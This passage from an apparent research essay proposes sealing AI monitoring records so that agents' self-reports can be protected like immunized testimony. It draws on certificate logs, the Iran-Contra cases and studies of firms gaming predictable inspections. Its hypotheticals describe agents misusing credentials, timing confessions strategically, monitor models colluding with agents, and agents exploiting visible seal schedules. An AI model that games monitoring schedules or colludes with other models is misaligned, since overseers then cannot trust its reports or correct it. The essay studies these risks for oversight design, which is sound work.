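Certificate Transparency is closer to the outside record that self-reports would need. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and the companies that issue the certificates enter each one in public logs so that others can spot fraudulent ones. Each log's operator gives the issuer a signed receipt, promising to publish the entry within a stated time called the maximum merge delay.

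The usual limit under the older log design was 24 hours (86,400 seconds). Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows at most one minute for the newer design. An earlier announcement, *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, had proposed ten seconds. DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that the shorter limit helps people detect certificates quickly, and that Chrome's team expects entries to be retrievable almost immediately.

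Greater speed did not require a more expensive system. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) that the new design makes very large, reliable logs easier to run on comparatively modest resources. It planned to close its older logs by the end of February 2026, according to Aas (2025) in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the newer kind as in operation. This is good evidence that the older logs' long delays were due more to their design than to unavoidable expense.

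The merge delay limits how long the log may take to publish an entry after receiving it, which is not quite the same as the gap between seals. An operator could still wait an hour before submitting anything, so an AI operator would need limits on both the wait before submission and the merge delay. Until the log publishes an entry, everyone else has to trust the log's receipt.

Slides from Transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs, list cases in which logs broke these promises. Logs missed deadlines in 2016 and 2024 and three more in 2025. In five other cases, the latest in 2025, logs issued receipts for certificates and then failed to include them. The slides recommend that a log issue no receipt until it has signed and stored the new version of its tree. A busy log then slows down instead of issuing receipts for certificates it may not include in time. The outside party in an intake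 seal should follow the same rule and store the log head before it signs the agent's receipt.

### Costs that remain

**Storage.** At one event per second, the Agent Flight Recorder's 512-byte records add up to about 44 megabytes per agent per day. Sealing more often barely increases this, since each extra anchor adds only a few dozen bytes. Transcripts and monitors' notes take up more space, and the operator has to keep them for as long as anyone might dispute a self-report. If the operator loses the text of the 10:20 flag, the anchor still proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover the text. The operator could also lose the text deliberately. Giving an outsider a second copy would prevent that, with some loss of privacy.

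A hash hides a record only if the record is hard to guess. In the three-record example, the proof for the flag includes the hash of the 10:05 entry, so an outsider could hash likely versions of that entry until one matched. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

The Agent Flight Recorder gives every event its own encryption key, so an auditor can read three events out of a thousand without seeing the rest. But anyone who obtains a batch's key, for example through a court order, can read every event in the batch. Smaller batches would limit that exposure, which is another reason to seal often. Data-protection law may require an operator to erase personal information. Kodathala's system can clear the encrypted contents and leave the chain intact, but nobody can then check what the erased record contained.

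**Dependence on the outside party.** *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) gives Chrome's availability requirement as 99%, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. An operator that relied on one such log would occasionally have gaps much longer than scheduled. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) describes how Let's Encrypt schedules planned maintenance so that its two logs are never down together. Using several witnesses, as in the intake seal, also protects against downtime, and it helps if one log hides entries. Figuera points out that a log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass their checks.

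Blockchains are less dependent on a single company, but their timing is harder to control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that an anchor counts only from when the ledger includes it, and congestion or fees can affect when that happens. Such delays are tolerable for background seals made every few minutes, but poorly suited to an intake seal, because the operator would have to leave the report unopened until the ledger included the anchor.

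Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain because the parties to a dispute don't have to agree on a trusted intermediary in advance. They did not test it against a timestamp authority or an ordinary public log, and they accept that either may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on one beforehand. An operator that promises to protect self-reports can name its witnesses when it makes the promise, so it has less need for a blockchain.

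Someone has to notice when an anchor is late or a log fails. Acer describes a monitoring program that tests certificate logs almost continuously. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the problems it finds and aim to respond within 24 hours. More efficient hashing doesn't reduce this work. Google does it to protect its own browser, but it isn't obvious who would have a similar reason to check an AI operator's seals. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators put up a deposit that anyone who proves tampering could claim.

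## Court cases on evidence fixed before compelled testimony

No court has ruled on sealed monitoring records. But American prosecutors have sealed their evidence before a witness gave protected testimony, and later had to defend that evidence in court. The best-documented example is the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. The prosecutors sealed their files early and kept away from the testimony, but courts still overturned the convictions of both central figures.

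### Ten days' notice

If someone refuses to testify before Congress for fear of self-incrimination, Congress can ask a federal court to compel the testimony in exchange for immunity. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional proceedings* (18 U.S.C. § 6005), Congress must notify the Attorney General at least ten days before making that request. The Attorney General can then have the court delay the order for up to twenty more days. With the full delay, prosecutors have at least thirty days to prepare.

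Judge Wright wrote in *In the Matter of the Application of the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* (1981) that one purpose of the notice was to allow time to prepare evidence. The subcommittee wanted William Cammisano, who was in prison for extortion, to testify about organized crime. The Justice Department waived the notice period, and the Senate's lawyer applied for the order compelling his testimony after only eight days. Cammisano argued that this made the order invalid.

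Wright found two purposes in the provision's drafting history. The notice let the Department try to talk Congress out of granting immunity and "insulate from the immunity grant any incriminating data already in his files". Both purposes benefited only the Department, so it was free to waive the notice.

A witness therefore cannot insist on the full notice period to make prosecutors record their evidence before the testimony. This makes sense because prosecutors bear the burden of proof, so the lack of an earlier record hurts them rather than the witness.

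Neither the statute nor the Cammisano decision sets out how to insulate the files. The closest thing to a standard method is the Department of Justice's signed and dated memorandum, described earlier. The department's guidance reserves the memorandum for witnesses whom the government might prosecute over the matters in their testimony. The memorandum is weaker proof of its date than a seal, because it goes into the prosecutors' own file and outsiders have to trust the prosecutors about when it was written.

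### What the Iran-Contra prosecutors sealed

In November 1986, a Lebanese newspaper reported that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Officials had diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel group, although Congress had barred intelligence agencies from giving them military support. Congress began investigating, and a panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as Independent Counsel to prosecute any crimes.

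Both investigations focused on Oliver North, a White House aide; John Poindexter, a former national security adviser; and Albert Hakim, a businessman. In January 1987, Walsh warned Congress that immunity would create serious and "perhaps insurmountable" barriers to prosecuting anyone who received it. Congress granted immunity to all three anyway. The dates in the table come from *United States v. Poindexter* (Gesell, 1988), the trial judge's ruling on whether the prosecution had used their testimony.

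| Witness | Immunity order | First public testimony | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakim | April 10, 1987 | June 3, 1987 | 54 |
| Poindexter | May 1, 1987 | July 15, 1987 | 75 |
| North | June 3, 1987 | July 7, 1987 | 34 |

Hakim's order came first, so April 10 became the cut-off date. Walsh submitted sealed evidence against Hakim to the federal court in Washington that same week, according to an anonymous source in the Los Angeles Times' *Evidence Citing Hakim Believed Given to Court* (1987). Court records are consistent with this account. Gesell lists an April 10 order authorizing the court clerk to take custody of sealed "canned" material. "Canning" was the lawyers' slang for recording evidence before anyone could be exposed to protected testimony. Gesell adds that the prosecutors had separated and sealed their documents, interviews and leads from before that date.

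The April 10 material predated the prosecutors' first interview with Richard Secord, Hakim's business partner, on April 29. They had nearly 950 pages of transcript from him before North or Poindexter testified in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Walsh Tells of 'Breaches' in Shield* (1988), Walsh told the court that his staff also sealed several envelopes of evidence before North testified and put them under federal guard. If those envelopes contained the Secord transcripts, they held much of what the prosecutors had learned since April 10.

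Walsh also tried to keep his staff from learning what the witnesses had said. He forbade 27 lawyers, 35 FBI agents and 11 tax investigators to watch the testimony or read about it. Colleagues not working on the prosecution cut references to the testimony out of newspapers and transcripts before the prosecutors saw them.

These precautions sometimes failed. A lawyer named John Douglass kept a record of the failures and handled about 75 reports of accidental exposure between July 1987 and April 1988. Most involved a headline or a few words of a broadcast. Walsh had heard fragments about six times, and one staff lawyer moved to other work after hearing some of the testimony. Gesell read the file and thought only two or three of the reports were significant.

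### Why the trial judge was satisfied

In June 1988, Gesell refused to dismiss the charges, having concentrated on how the prosecutors found their evidence. The grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, had never received the immunized testimony, and its members had been repeatedly warned to avoid news about it. Two bound volumes documented the leads to every important trial witness, all of whom the prosecutors had known about before April 10, 1987.

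The record of accidental exposures also helped the prosecutors, because Gesell read it as evidence that they had been careful. An operator might benefit from keeping a similar record of everyone who comes across a self-report by accident, since a file of 75 small lapses is probably more believable than a claim of none.

The witnesses had taken fewer precautions. Gesell accepted that many of them had refreshed their memories by watching the immunized testimony, reading about it or answering questions about it. He did not think this mattered if they told the truth about events they knew firsthand. He wrote that memory can be "stirred by a shaggy dog or a broken promise", and that no court could work out what these witnesses would otherwise have remembered.

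North went on trial, and in May 1989 a jury convicted him on three counts.

### Why the appeals court vacated North's convictions

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, vacated all three convictions in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). It objected that the trial judge had checked how prosecutors found their witnesses, but not whether North's compelled testimony had influenced what those witnesses said. The court agreed that the prosecutors themselves had avoided any significant exposure to the testimony.

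In the majority's view, witnesses use protected testimony if it refreshes their memories, helps them organize their accounts or leads them to change what they say. It does not matter who exposed them to the testimony or whether the resulting account is true. The majority imagined a witness who has completely forgotten an event, listens from the gallery while the defendant describes it under immunity, and then testifies about it at the trial. The prosecutor needs no lead to find this witness, but the evidence still comes from the defendant's own words.

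Some of the real witnesses had studied North's testimony closely. Justice Department officials watched it to prepare the Attorney General, who then testified before the grand jury seven times. A CIA lawyer videotaped most of it and annotated the transcripts. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor as national security adviser, troubled the D.C. Circuit most. He had testified to both Congress and the grand jury before North testified. After hearing North, he asked to appear before Congress again, revised his account, and recalled things he had not mentioned. He was then a key witness at North's trial, but nobody had examined how much of his evidence there came from North's testimony.

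The D.C. Circuit ordered a hearing to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecutors had to show only that it was more likely than not that each witness had made no use of North's testimony, but any use at all counted, and they would lose if the evidence left the matter uncertain. They could succeed by showing that a witness had never encountered the testimony, or that they had recorded all of the witness's evidence before the witness encountered it.

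The sealed files played almost no part in this decision. Walsh relied on them on appeal, but North's lawyer said the trial judge had never seen them, and Walsh's lawyer did not dispute this. In April 1988, a court order had moved the sealed material from the clerk's office to a secure facility run by Walsh's own office. The D.C. Circuit said it could not tell how much weight the files deserved.

For operators, this means that a seal proves nothing in a dispute unless someone opens the snapshot and compares it with the evidence. It also means that returning sealed files to the side that made them, without an anchor, gives others reason to suspect that someone has changed them.

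Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented after reading the grand jury transcripts herself and comparing them with the witnesses' earlier statements. By her later account, prosecutors had recorded the content of all but one relevant grand jury witness's testimony before North's compelled testimony, and that one witness added nothing that others had not covered. She also noted that North's lawyers could not identify a single tainted statement. The majority answered that a judge's private reading could not replace cross-examination, and that North did not have to identify the tainted evidence.

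### What changed on rehearing

Walsh asked the judges to reconsider. In a second opinion that November, *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the majority kept its decision but softened the requirements. Canning was one way to prove that a witness's evidence was independent, but prosecutors could try any other. A judge might safely clear a witness who had seen only a newspaper headline. If a witness had written down an account before the exposure, the defendant would have to offer reasons to doubt it.

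The D.C. Circuit also asked whether the protected testimony led the witness to come forward at all, which canning cannot easily settle. It noted that three other federal appeals courts required prosecutors to prove that the testimony had not done so. A statement recorded in May shows what a witness knew then, but not why the witness agreed to testify in December. Similarly, a sealed flag in AI monitoring might be genuine but have sat unread among thousands of others until a confession gave someone a reason to open it.

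Wald was not satisfied. She summed up the original rule as "either can the witness or can his testimony" and thought it unworkable, because one witness's answer suggests new questions for earlier witnesses, so prosecutors cannot record all the testimony they will need at trial in advance. She also feared that officials who wanted to protect a colleague could disqualify themselves as witnesses by studying the colleague's immunized testimony. The majority replied that prosecutors should record these officials' evidence first, and that an Independent Counsel could presumably charge anyone who sabotaged the investigation.

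She suggested a compromise in which prosecutors would first show that their leads and questions were independent, that witnesses had been told to speak only from personal knowledge, and that the defence had all the witnesses' earlier recorded statements. The judge would then have to hold a hearing only if the defence pointed to a specific sign of taint, such as a contradiction between a witness's earlier and later accounts. The prosecutors would still bear the final burden of proof.

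This compromise would suit AI monitoring better than it suited North's case, provided that an independent reviewer looked for signs of taint on the reporter's behalf. If a human analyst's notes are sealed, software can list every change the analyst made after reading a self-report. The reviewer could then hold a full inquiry only when a change mattered.

Walsh dropped the case against North before the hearing the court had ordered. According to *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, a chapter of the Independent Counsel's final report, he did so because he thought meeting the requirements would be very difficult and enormously burdensome.

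### The witness who could not separate his memories

In *United States v. Poindexter* (1989), Judge Harold Greene, who tried Poindexter separately, compared the evidence in much more detail. He required the prosecutors to summarize what each of 47 potential witnesses would say, then checked the summaries against what the witnesses had told investigators before July 15, 1987, when Poindexter began testifying in public.

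For most witnesses, all the expected evidence was already on record. Several others would discuss only subjects Poindexter had not covered, or would add only trivial details to their earlier statements. Greene could not determine from documents alone whether the remaining five witnesses were independent, so he let Poindexter's lawyers cross-examine them about it. A reviewer with sealed monitor outputs could sort evidence in much the same way.

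Kenneth deGraffenried, one of the five, had given a sworn account in June 1987 but was hazy about some events. He later heard Poindexter describe them differently, which made him more confident in his own version. Greene allowed him to testify because his account had stayed consistent.

North, another of the five, was the hardest to assess. He had spent days watching and studying Poindexter's testimony, and he said he could no longer separate it from his own memories. Greene suspected that North was protecting a former colleague, but at first gave Poindexter the benefit of the doubt. He limited North's testimony to what North had said before July 15, 1987, and to subjects that Poindexter had not covered.

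At the earlier hearing, North had admitted seeing Poindexter destroy a piece of paper, but said he had learned what it was only from Poindexter's testimony to Congress. By March 1990, Greene had rejected that claim as "totally incredible". He required North to testify that he had seen Poindexter destroy a document in which President Reagan had retroactively authorized an arms shipment to Iran. The jury convicted Poindexter on all five counts.

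In *United States of America v. John M. Poindexter* (1991), the D.C. Circuit reversed all five convictions in an opinion by Ginsburg. The majority reasoned that even if Greene was right to disbelieve North, that did not prove that Poindexter's testimony had left North's memory unaffected. The prosecutors had to prove this and had offered no other evidence of it. Ginsburg also cited deGraffenried's strengthened memory as an example of influence that Greene should have counted as use of the testimony.

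The trial had taken place before the *North* decision set this stricter standard. The majority still refused to give the prosecutors another hearing on North's evidence, because they had already had every reason to produce whatever proof they had. Chief Judge Abner Mikva accepted the standard but thought it unfair not to let the prosecutors try to meet it. He wrote that, under the new rule, all future defendants needed was "a well timed case of amnesia".

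*Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* raises a related objection. Courts sometimes treat a finding that a witness lied as evidence that the opposite of what the witness said is true, so Greene's finding that North lied about his memory could have helped prove that his memory was unaffected.

Mikva's worry about feigned amnesia is serious when a witness sympathizes with the defendant, as North did. But a witness who feigns amnesia can keep out only what he has not already put on record. Greene's first ruling would still have let North repeat what he had told Congress before Poindexter testified. The prosecutors had difficulty because North had not yet identified the destroyed document in any of those statements.

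### People who read the testimony but do not testify

Investigators and prosecutors can also use protected testimony without presenting any evidence taken from it, for example to decide whom to charge, which witnesses to call or whether to accept a plea bargain. Lawyers call this nonevidentiary use, and the federal appeals courts disagree about whether *Kastigar* forbids it.

In 1973, the Eighth Circuit ruled against all such uses after a prosecutor had read three volumes of a defendant's testimony without realizing it was immunized. The Third Circuit took a similar view. The First, Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits were more permissive, partly because a strict rule would turn limited immunity into complete immunity whenever a prosecutor saw the testimony. Greene thought even the Eighth Circuit had since retreated. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in North's case because the prosecutors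 had avoided significant exposure to his testimony.

The circuits also disagree about grand juries. The Second Circuit has dismissed charges when the same grand jury both heard the immunized testimony and indicted the witness. The D.C. Circuit lets prosecutors try to prove that the testimony had no influence, but it held in *United States v. De Diego* (1975) that they must prove this for every part of the case.

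An operator would have to choose between these approaches before it invited self-reports. Suppose an engineer reads an agent's confession and decides to withdraw the agent, but cites only a flag that the operator sealed before the confession. The permissive courts would probably accept this, because the flag is independent of the confession. The strict courts would reject it if the confession had influenced the decision. The strict rule protects the agent more, but under it the operator must assign the decision to someone who has not read the confession.

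The engineer might also come across the confession in an ordinary transcript without realizing that the operator had promised to protect it. Under the strict view, this would be no excuse, because the D.C. Circuit considered a prosecutor's ignorance relevant to good faith but not to whether the compelled testimony had been used.

### Analysts and monitors that have read the confession

No court in either Iran-Contra case excluded evidence that prosecutors could show they had recorded before the protected testimony. The difficulty came from people who continued to give evidence after hearing that testimony. But the courts did not fully test the sealed records. In North's case, the trial judge apparently never saw the files, and Ginsburg did not decide whether Greene's comparison procedure was adequate.

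The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994) fits the same pattern. The government had developed information in breach of an immunity agreement. The trial judge found that the charges rested entirely on a witness who had learned none of that information before testifying, and so could not have passed it to the grand jury.

These rules protect human defendants, and no court has applied them to an AI system. There are also few cases, and the two Iran-Contra appeals came from one divided court. North testified on national television for six days, whereas a company might be able to restrict a confession to a handful of people. An AI agent might also have more control over timing than these witnesses did. Congress decided when to call them and gave the prosecutors ample warning, so the cases provide little evidence about how an agent would behave if it could choose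 when to report.

In AI monitoring, the closest equivalents to the exposed witnesses are human analysts and monitor models that read a confession and then write more about the same conduct. Suppose an analyst opens the 10:20 flag about the database credential and writes at 10:22 that misuse is 60% likely. The agent reports itself at 10:25, and the operator seals the analyst's note before opening the report. At 10:40, after reading the report, the analyst raises the estimate to 95% and adds that the agent copied customer records.

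Under *North*, the operator could use the 10:22 note, but it could use the higher estimate or the new allegation only if it proved that the confession had not influenced them. The higher estimate resembles deGraffenried's strengthened memory, and the new allegation resembles McFarlane's revised account. Telling the analyst to disregard the confession would not be enough, because the D.C. Circuit found such instructions inadequate for human witnesses.

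An operator can re-run the sealed version of a monitor model, whereas nobody could restore North's memory to what it was before Poindexter testified.

This works only if the operator has kept the confession out of everything else that shapes the monitor's output. If someone reads the confession and then rewrites the monitor's instructions so that it looks for misused credentials, the new version is like an exposed witness, even though it never received the confession. The same applies to a monitor retrained on the confession or sharing a memory store with the agent.

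Convenient amnesia could also occur in AI monitoring. An operator that fears a regulator might circulate an agent's confession to all its analysts, then claim that none of them can say what they knew beforehand. A monitor model that favours the agent might disqualify itself by deliberately reading the confession. The D.C. Circuit's advice to record hostile witnesses' evidence before they are exposed to compelled testimony applies here too. An operator should therefore take particular care to seal the outputs of any monitor that might side with the agent, such as another copy of the same model, as soon as the monitor produces them.

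## Field studies of behaviour around known inspection and reporting dates

Congress decided when the Iran-Contra witnesses would speak, but factories, nursing homes, restaurants and company executives have more control over their timing. Economists have studied whether they use it. A regulator usually sees how a firm behaves only while inspecting it, so researchers need a second record that continues between inspections, such as satellite readings, payrolls or share prices.

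### Cleaner air every sixth day

American counties must keep fine particles in the air below federal limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and it can lose federal highway money. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of the particle monitors ran only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published before each year began. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to track pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites on the other five days.

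Pollution stayed level through the six-day cycle except on the monitored day, when it dropped. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends. Because five days in six are unmonitored, an average of only the monitored days is about 1.3% too low.

Weather and working weeks don't follow six-day cycles, so little else could explain the drop. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to create a gap, and found none around monitors that ran every day or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. After 490 closures of six-day sites, a gap of 2.1% disappeared. Pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and barely changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than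 moving it to other days.

The response was much larger when a county was in danger of failing. The gap exceeded 7% after a month in which particle levels were above the annual limit, but Zou found no gap after a month of much cleaner air. AI agents might likewise time their self-reports only when they have a lot to lose, and a test that averaged over all reports could easily miss this behaviour.

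Local governments seem to have helped lower pollution on monitored days. They issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy on high-pollution days, and Zou found that these warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. State and local agencies also help run the monitors, so they are like an operator that keeps its AI agent's logs and shares the agent's interest in a clean record.

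At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. These are different sites, but regulators tend to sample more often where pollution is worse, which should make gaming more tempting there. Zou cautions that a response does appear at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. According to 1993 EPA figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling, so six times as many samples cost about twice as much.

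The main weakness is the satellite measure. The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and records particles in the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe. Zou also cannot tell which factories or drivers cut back.

Later figures for three-day schedules are less encouraging. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, examined underreporting at sites with predictable, intermittent schedules. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot levels were 9% higher when three-day monitors were off, and about 4% higher when some daily monitors went down. These figures could be consistent with Zou's average if they describe only the sites where a gap appeared.

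The 4% figure concerns outages, not scheduled days off. A monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its required readings, and in many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it could let a monitor go down on a day when it expected high pollution. But a fire or a power failure could both stop a monitor and raise pollution, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone did this. An operator's seals would raise the same suspicion if they failed mostly on days when its agents had misbehaved.

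### Nursing homes that can guess the date

Inspections of American nursing homes are unannounced, but managers can guess roughly when the next one will come. Federal law requires an inspection at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, and 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one.

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, 2026) tracked homes between inspections, using daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and patient records from 2013 to 2019. They combined staffing hours with the use of restraints and antipsychotic drugs into a single index of effort, and compared each home's effort with its own level in the middle of its inspection cycle. Effort declined for about 20 weeks after an inspection, a period when inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It then stayed low until about week 35, after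 which the next inspection became likely and effort rose again. Patients' survival followed the same pattern.

Effort responded strongly to a small risk of inspection and less to each further increase. A modest risk every week should therefore produce more effort over the year than eight months of almost no risk followed by a few months of high risk. In a model that Gandhi and colleagues built on these estimates, the threat of inspection already saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing unpredictable, with no extra inspections, would save about 89 more (10%). Increasing inspections by 10% on the current pattern would have the same benefit. In the 2025 version of the paper, the equivalent increase in inspections was 12%.

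Random inspections would give regulators 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week. Perfectly regular visits would save 12.9% fewer lives than the current pattern and give regulators less than 1% more information. These results agree with the theory described earlier, in which random inspections motivate better and periodic ones inform better, but here the loss of information is small.

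These predictions come from a model, not from a regulator that changed its schedule. Homes might also have had healthier patients when inspections were near, which would make their care look better than it was. Gandhi and colleagues checked this using patients' medical records from before admission and detected no change over the cycle, though the records may not capture every difference.

Nursing homes respond again once inspectors arrive. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that a home added about ten hours of nurses' work and nearly seven hours of nurse assistants' work on the day of the largest response. Admissions fell by up to 9%. Staffing returned to normal the day after the inspection ended. Inspection start dates are unreliable in these data, so Chen and Dillender cannot tell whether homes began preparing before the inspectors arrived.

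The inspections still helped distinguish better homes from worse ones. Chen and Dillender estimated that staying in a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. If most homes temporarily improve by similar amounts for an inspection, the ratings can still rank them correctly even though every score is too high. Reviews of AI agents at known times might likewise show which agents behave worse than others, but not how often any of them misbehaves.

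### Kitchens that learn an inspector is nearby

Many hotels, grocery stores and food courts in Los Angeles County contain several food businesses that the county inspects separately. When an inspector visits more than one on the same day, staff at the later ones may notice and have time to prepare. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) uses this to measure the value of surprise. It covers 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses between October 2015 and March 2018, and compares different inspections of the same business.

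Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when a business was the only one inspected in its building that day than when others there were inspected too. The absolute differences are small. The average rose from 3.59 violations to about 3.87, and from 0.17 to about 0.20 for the most serious kind.

The true effect of a warning is probably larger than the measured one. The first business an inspector visits gets no warning, but Makofske had to count it with the others because the data don't record the order of visits. However, an inspector with several kitchens to check in one day may look less closely at each, which would produce the same pattern without anyone preparing.

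The warning in this case came from inspections of other businesses. An operator that reviews or seals its agents' records one agent at a time could similarly warn the remaining agents if they share a workspace or can exchange messages. Sealing all their records together would avoid this.

### Stock options and the two-day filing rule

These inspection studies apply more directly to monitors and reviewers than to seals. The closest parallel to sealing is a change in how quickly American executives had to report their stock options.

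A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, which is usually the market price on the day of the grant. The option is worth more if that price was low. A company can exploit this by choosing a day in recent weeks when the shares were cheap and recording it as the grant date. An operator does much the same if it writes a flag at 10:50 and labels it 10:20.

Before August 29, 2002, executives often reported a grant to the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on a form that was not due until 45 days after the company's financial year ended. A grant made at the start of the year could therefore go unreported for more than thirteen months. From that date, a new rule required a report within two business days. Filing the report, like sealing a record, limits how far back a company can later date the grant, though it involves no investigation.

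If companies choose grant dates with hindsight, share prices should tend to fall before the recorded date and rise after it. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared 1,647 grants to chief executives in the 32 months before the rule with about 1,578 at similar companies in the 27 months after it. After removing the movements that wider market trends would predict, they found that before the rule, prices fell by 5.6% in the 30 trading days up to the grant and rose by 3.7% in the next 30. After the rule, both movements were about 1%.

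In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (2009), Heron and Lie used such patterns to estimate what fraction of grants companies had manipulated. If nobody chose dates with hindsight, the shares should do worse after the grant than before it about half the time. Suppose companies manipulate a fraction p of grants, and the shares always do better after those. The shares then do worse after a fraction q = (1 − p)/2 of all grants, so p = 1 − 2q. A q of 38.5%, for example, means companies manipulated 23% of grants. The table covers grants that were made at the market price and not on a regular yearly date.

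| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

For grants that executives reported within one day, the estimate was only 0.3%. The method also counts genuine grants that companies timed to come just before good news, but this low figure suggests that there were few of them. The method misses backdated grants for which the company chose a poor date, so the estimates may be too low overall.

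The rule came soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when investors were watching executives more closely, so some companies might have stopped backdating anyway. Heron and Lie answer that closer scrutiny would not explain why the price pattern persisted among late reports but disappeared among the quickest. But companies chose how quickly to report, and an honest company had no reason to wait. The 0.3% may therefore partly reflect honest companies choosing to report quickly, rather than an effect of quick reporting. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that the rule reduced backdating, though neither shows exactly by how much.

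The rule did little to prevent manipulation when companies reported late. In Heron and Lie's first study, 21% of grants after the rule were reported late, and the estimated rate of manipulation among them was almost as high as before the rule. A promise to seal every five minutes would have the same weakness if an operator could seal late without penalty. Half of the grants were reported two days after the grant, usually the last permitted day. Heron and Lie note that this could be ordinary procrastination or a way for companies to keep their choice of date open. Either way, it supports the earlier point that a deadline gives people little reason to report before it expires.

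Predictable dates made stock option grants harder to manipulate. Heron and Lie estimated that companies manipulated 18.9% of irregular grants from 1996 to 2005, but only 2.8% of grants dated within a day of the previous year's grant anniversary. A company that always grants options on the same date cannot pick a better one afterwards. The same reasoning favours fixed seal times when the operator is the one who might cheat.

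### A reward for reporting first

The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the Audit Policy, reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations before the authorities would have found them. A company that meets all nine conditions avoids the punitive part of a civil penalty. If it found the violation without a systematic audit, it can still avoid 75% of that part. The EPA may still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, which reduces the benefit of waiting to report in a way that a penalty discount alone would not.

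The company must report within 21 days of discovering the violation, and before the EPA or another agency "likely would have identified the problem". The policy lists events that end eligibility, including the start of an investigation, a complaint from a third party, notice of a citizens' lawsuit, and a whistleblower's report to the government. A company also gets no credit for a violation it found through legally required monitoring, such as a continuous emissions monitor.

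The extra credit suggested earlier for AI self-reports would likewise end once a monitor had flagged the act. But the EPA may still reduce the penalty for a company that reports in good faith without knowing that a civil investigation has begun. Similarly, an agent that cannot see its monitors' flags may report honestly a minute after one appears. Denying it all credit would seem harsh, but to give it any, the operator would need a reliable record of what the agent could see.

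The 21-day limit runs from the day any employee or agent of the company has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. EPA says companies now report most civil violations through an online system. Such a system can record when a report arrived, but not when someone at the company first suspected a problem. This is another reason for an operator to measure an AI agent's reporting delay from the act being reported.

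The original limit was ten days. According to EPA figures in FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures (19%) were late. Most of the late ones came 10 to 20 days after discovery, and about half met every other condition. The EPA concluded that many of these companies were acting in good faith and extended the limit. It could not infer a company's motives from the delay alone, and an operator would face the same problem with an AI's slow self-report.

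### What prompts a company to disclose

*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently faced enforcement measures. This suggests that companies report partly because they expect the regulator to find the violation anyway. Other researchers found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased use of the policy. Neither result comes from an experiment, and regulators may direct enforcement at facilities that have more violations to disclose. Researchers also cannot count the violations that companies found and kept secret.

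If fear of detection prompts agents to report themselves, an operator with good monitors should receive more self-reports. But many may come from agents that believe a monitor has already caught them, and it matters most for those reports whether the monitor's flag or the agent's confession came first.

Companies may also disclose violations selectively. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations disclosed under the policy tended to be minor. Searching for violations is risky, because if a company finds a serious one, a disgruntled employee could report it to the regulator. Regulators also scrutinize facilities less after a self-disclosure, especially those with good records, so a company could gain by reporting something small. AI agents could gain in the same way if their operator monitored them less after they confessed.

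### Predictability, visibility and gap length

Whether predictable timing is harmful depends on who might exploit it. Polluters and nursing homes used it to prepare for others' checks. Companies that granted options recorded the dates themselves, and a regular schedule left them less room to choose favourable ones. An operator therefore has reason to hide seal times from its agents, while outsiders have reason to want seal times that the operator cannot choose. The earlier proposal that an outsider should draw the seal times meets both needs.

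Keeping the exact date secret is not enough. Nursing homes did not know when inspectors would come, but they could tell from the time since the last visit when another was unlikely. An agent that can see past seals has the same advantage if the operator places one seal at a random time in each hour. Even same-day warning of an inspection seems to have helped staff in the Los Angeles kitchens improve their results.

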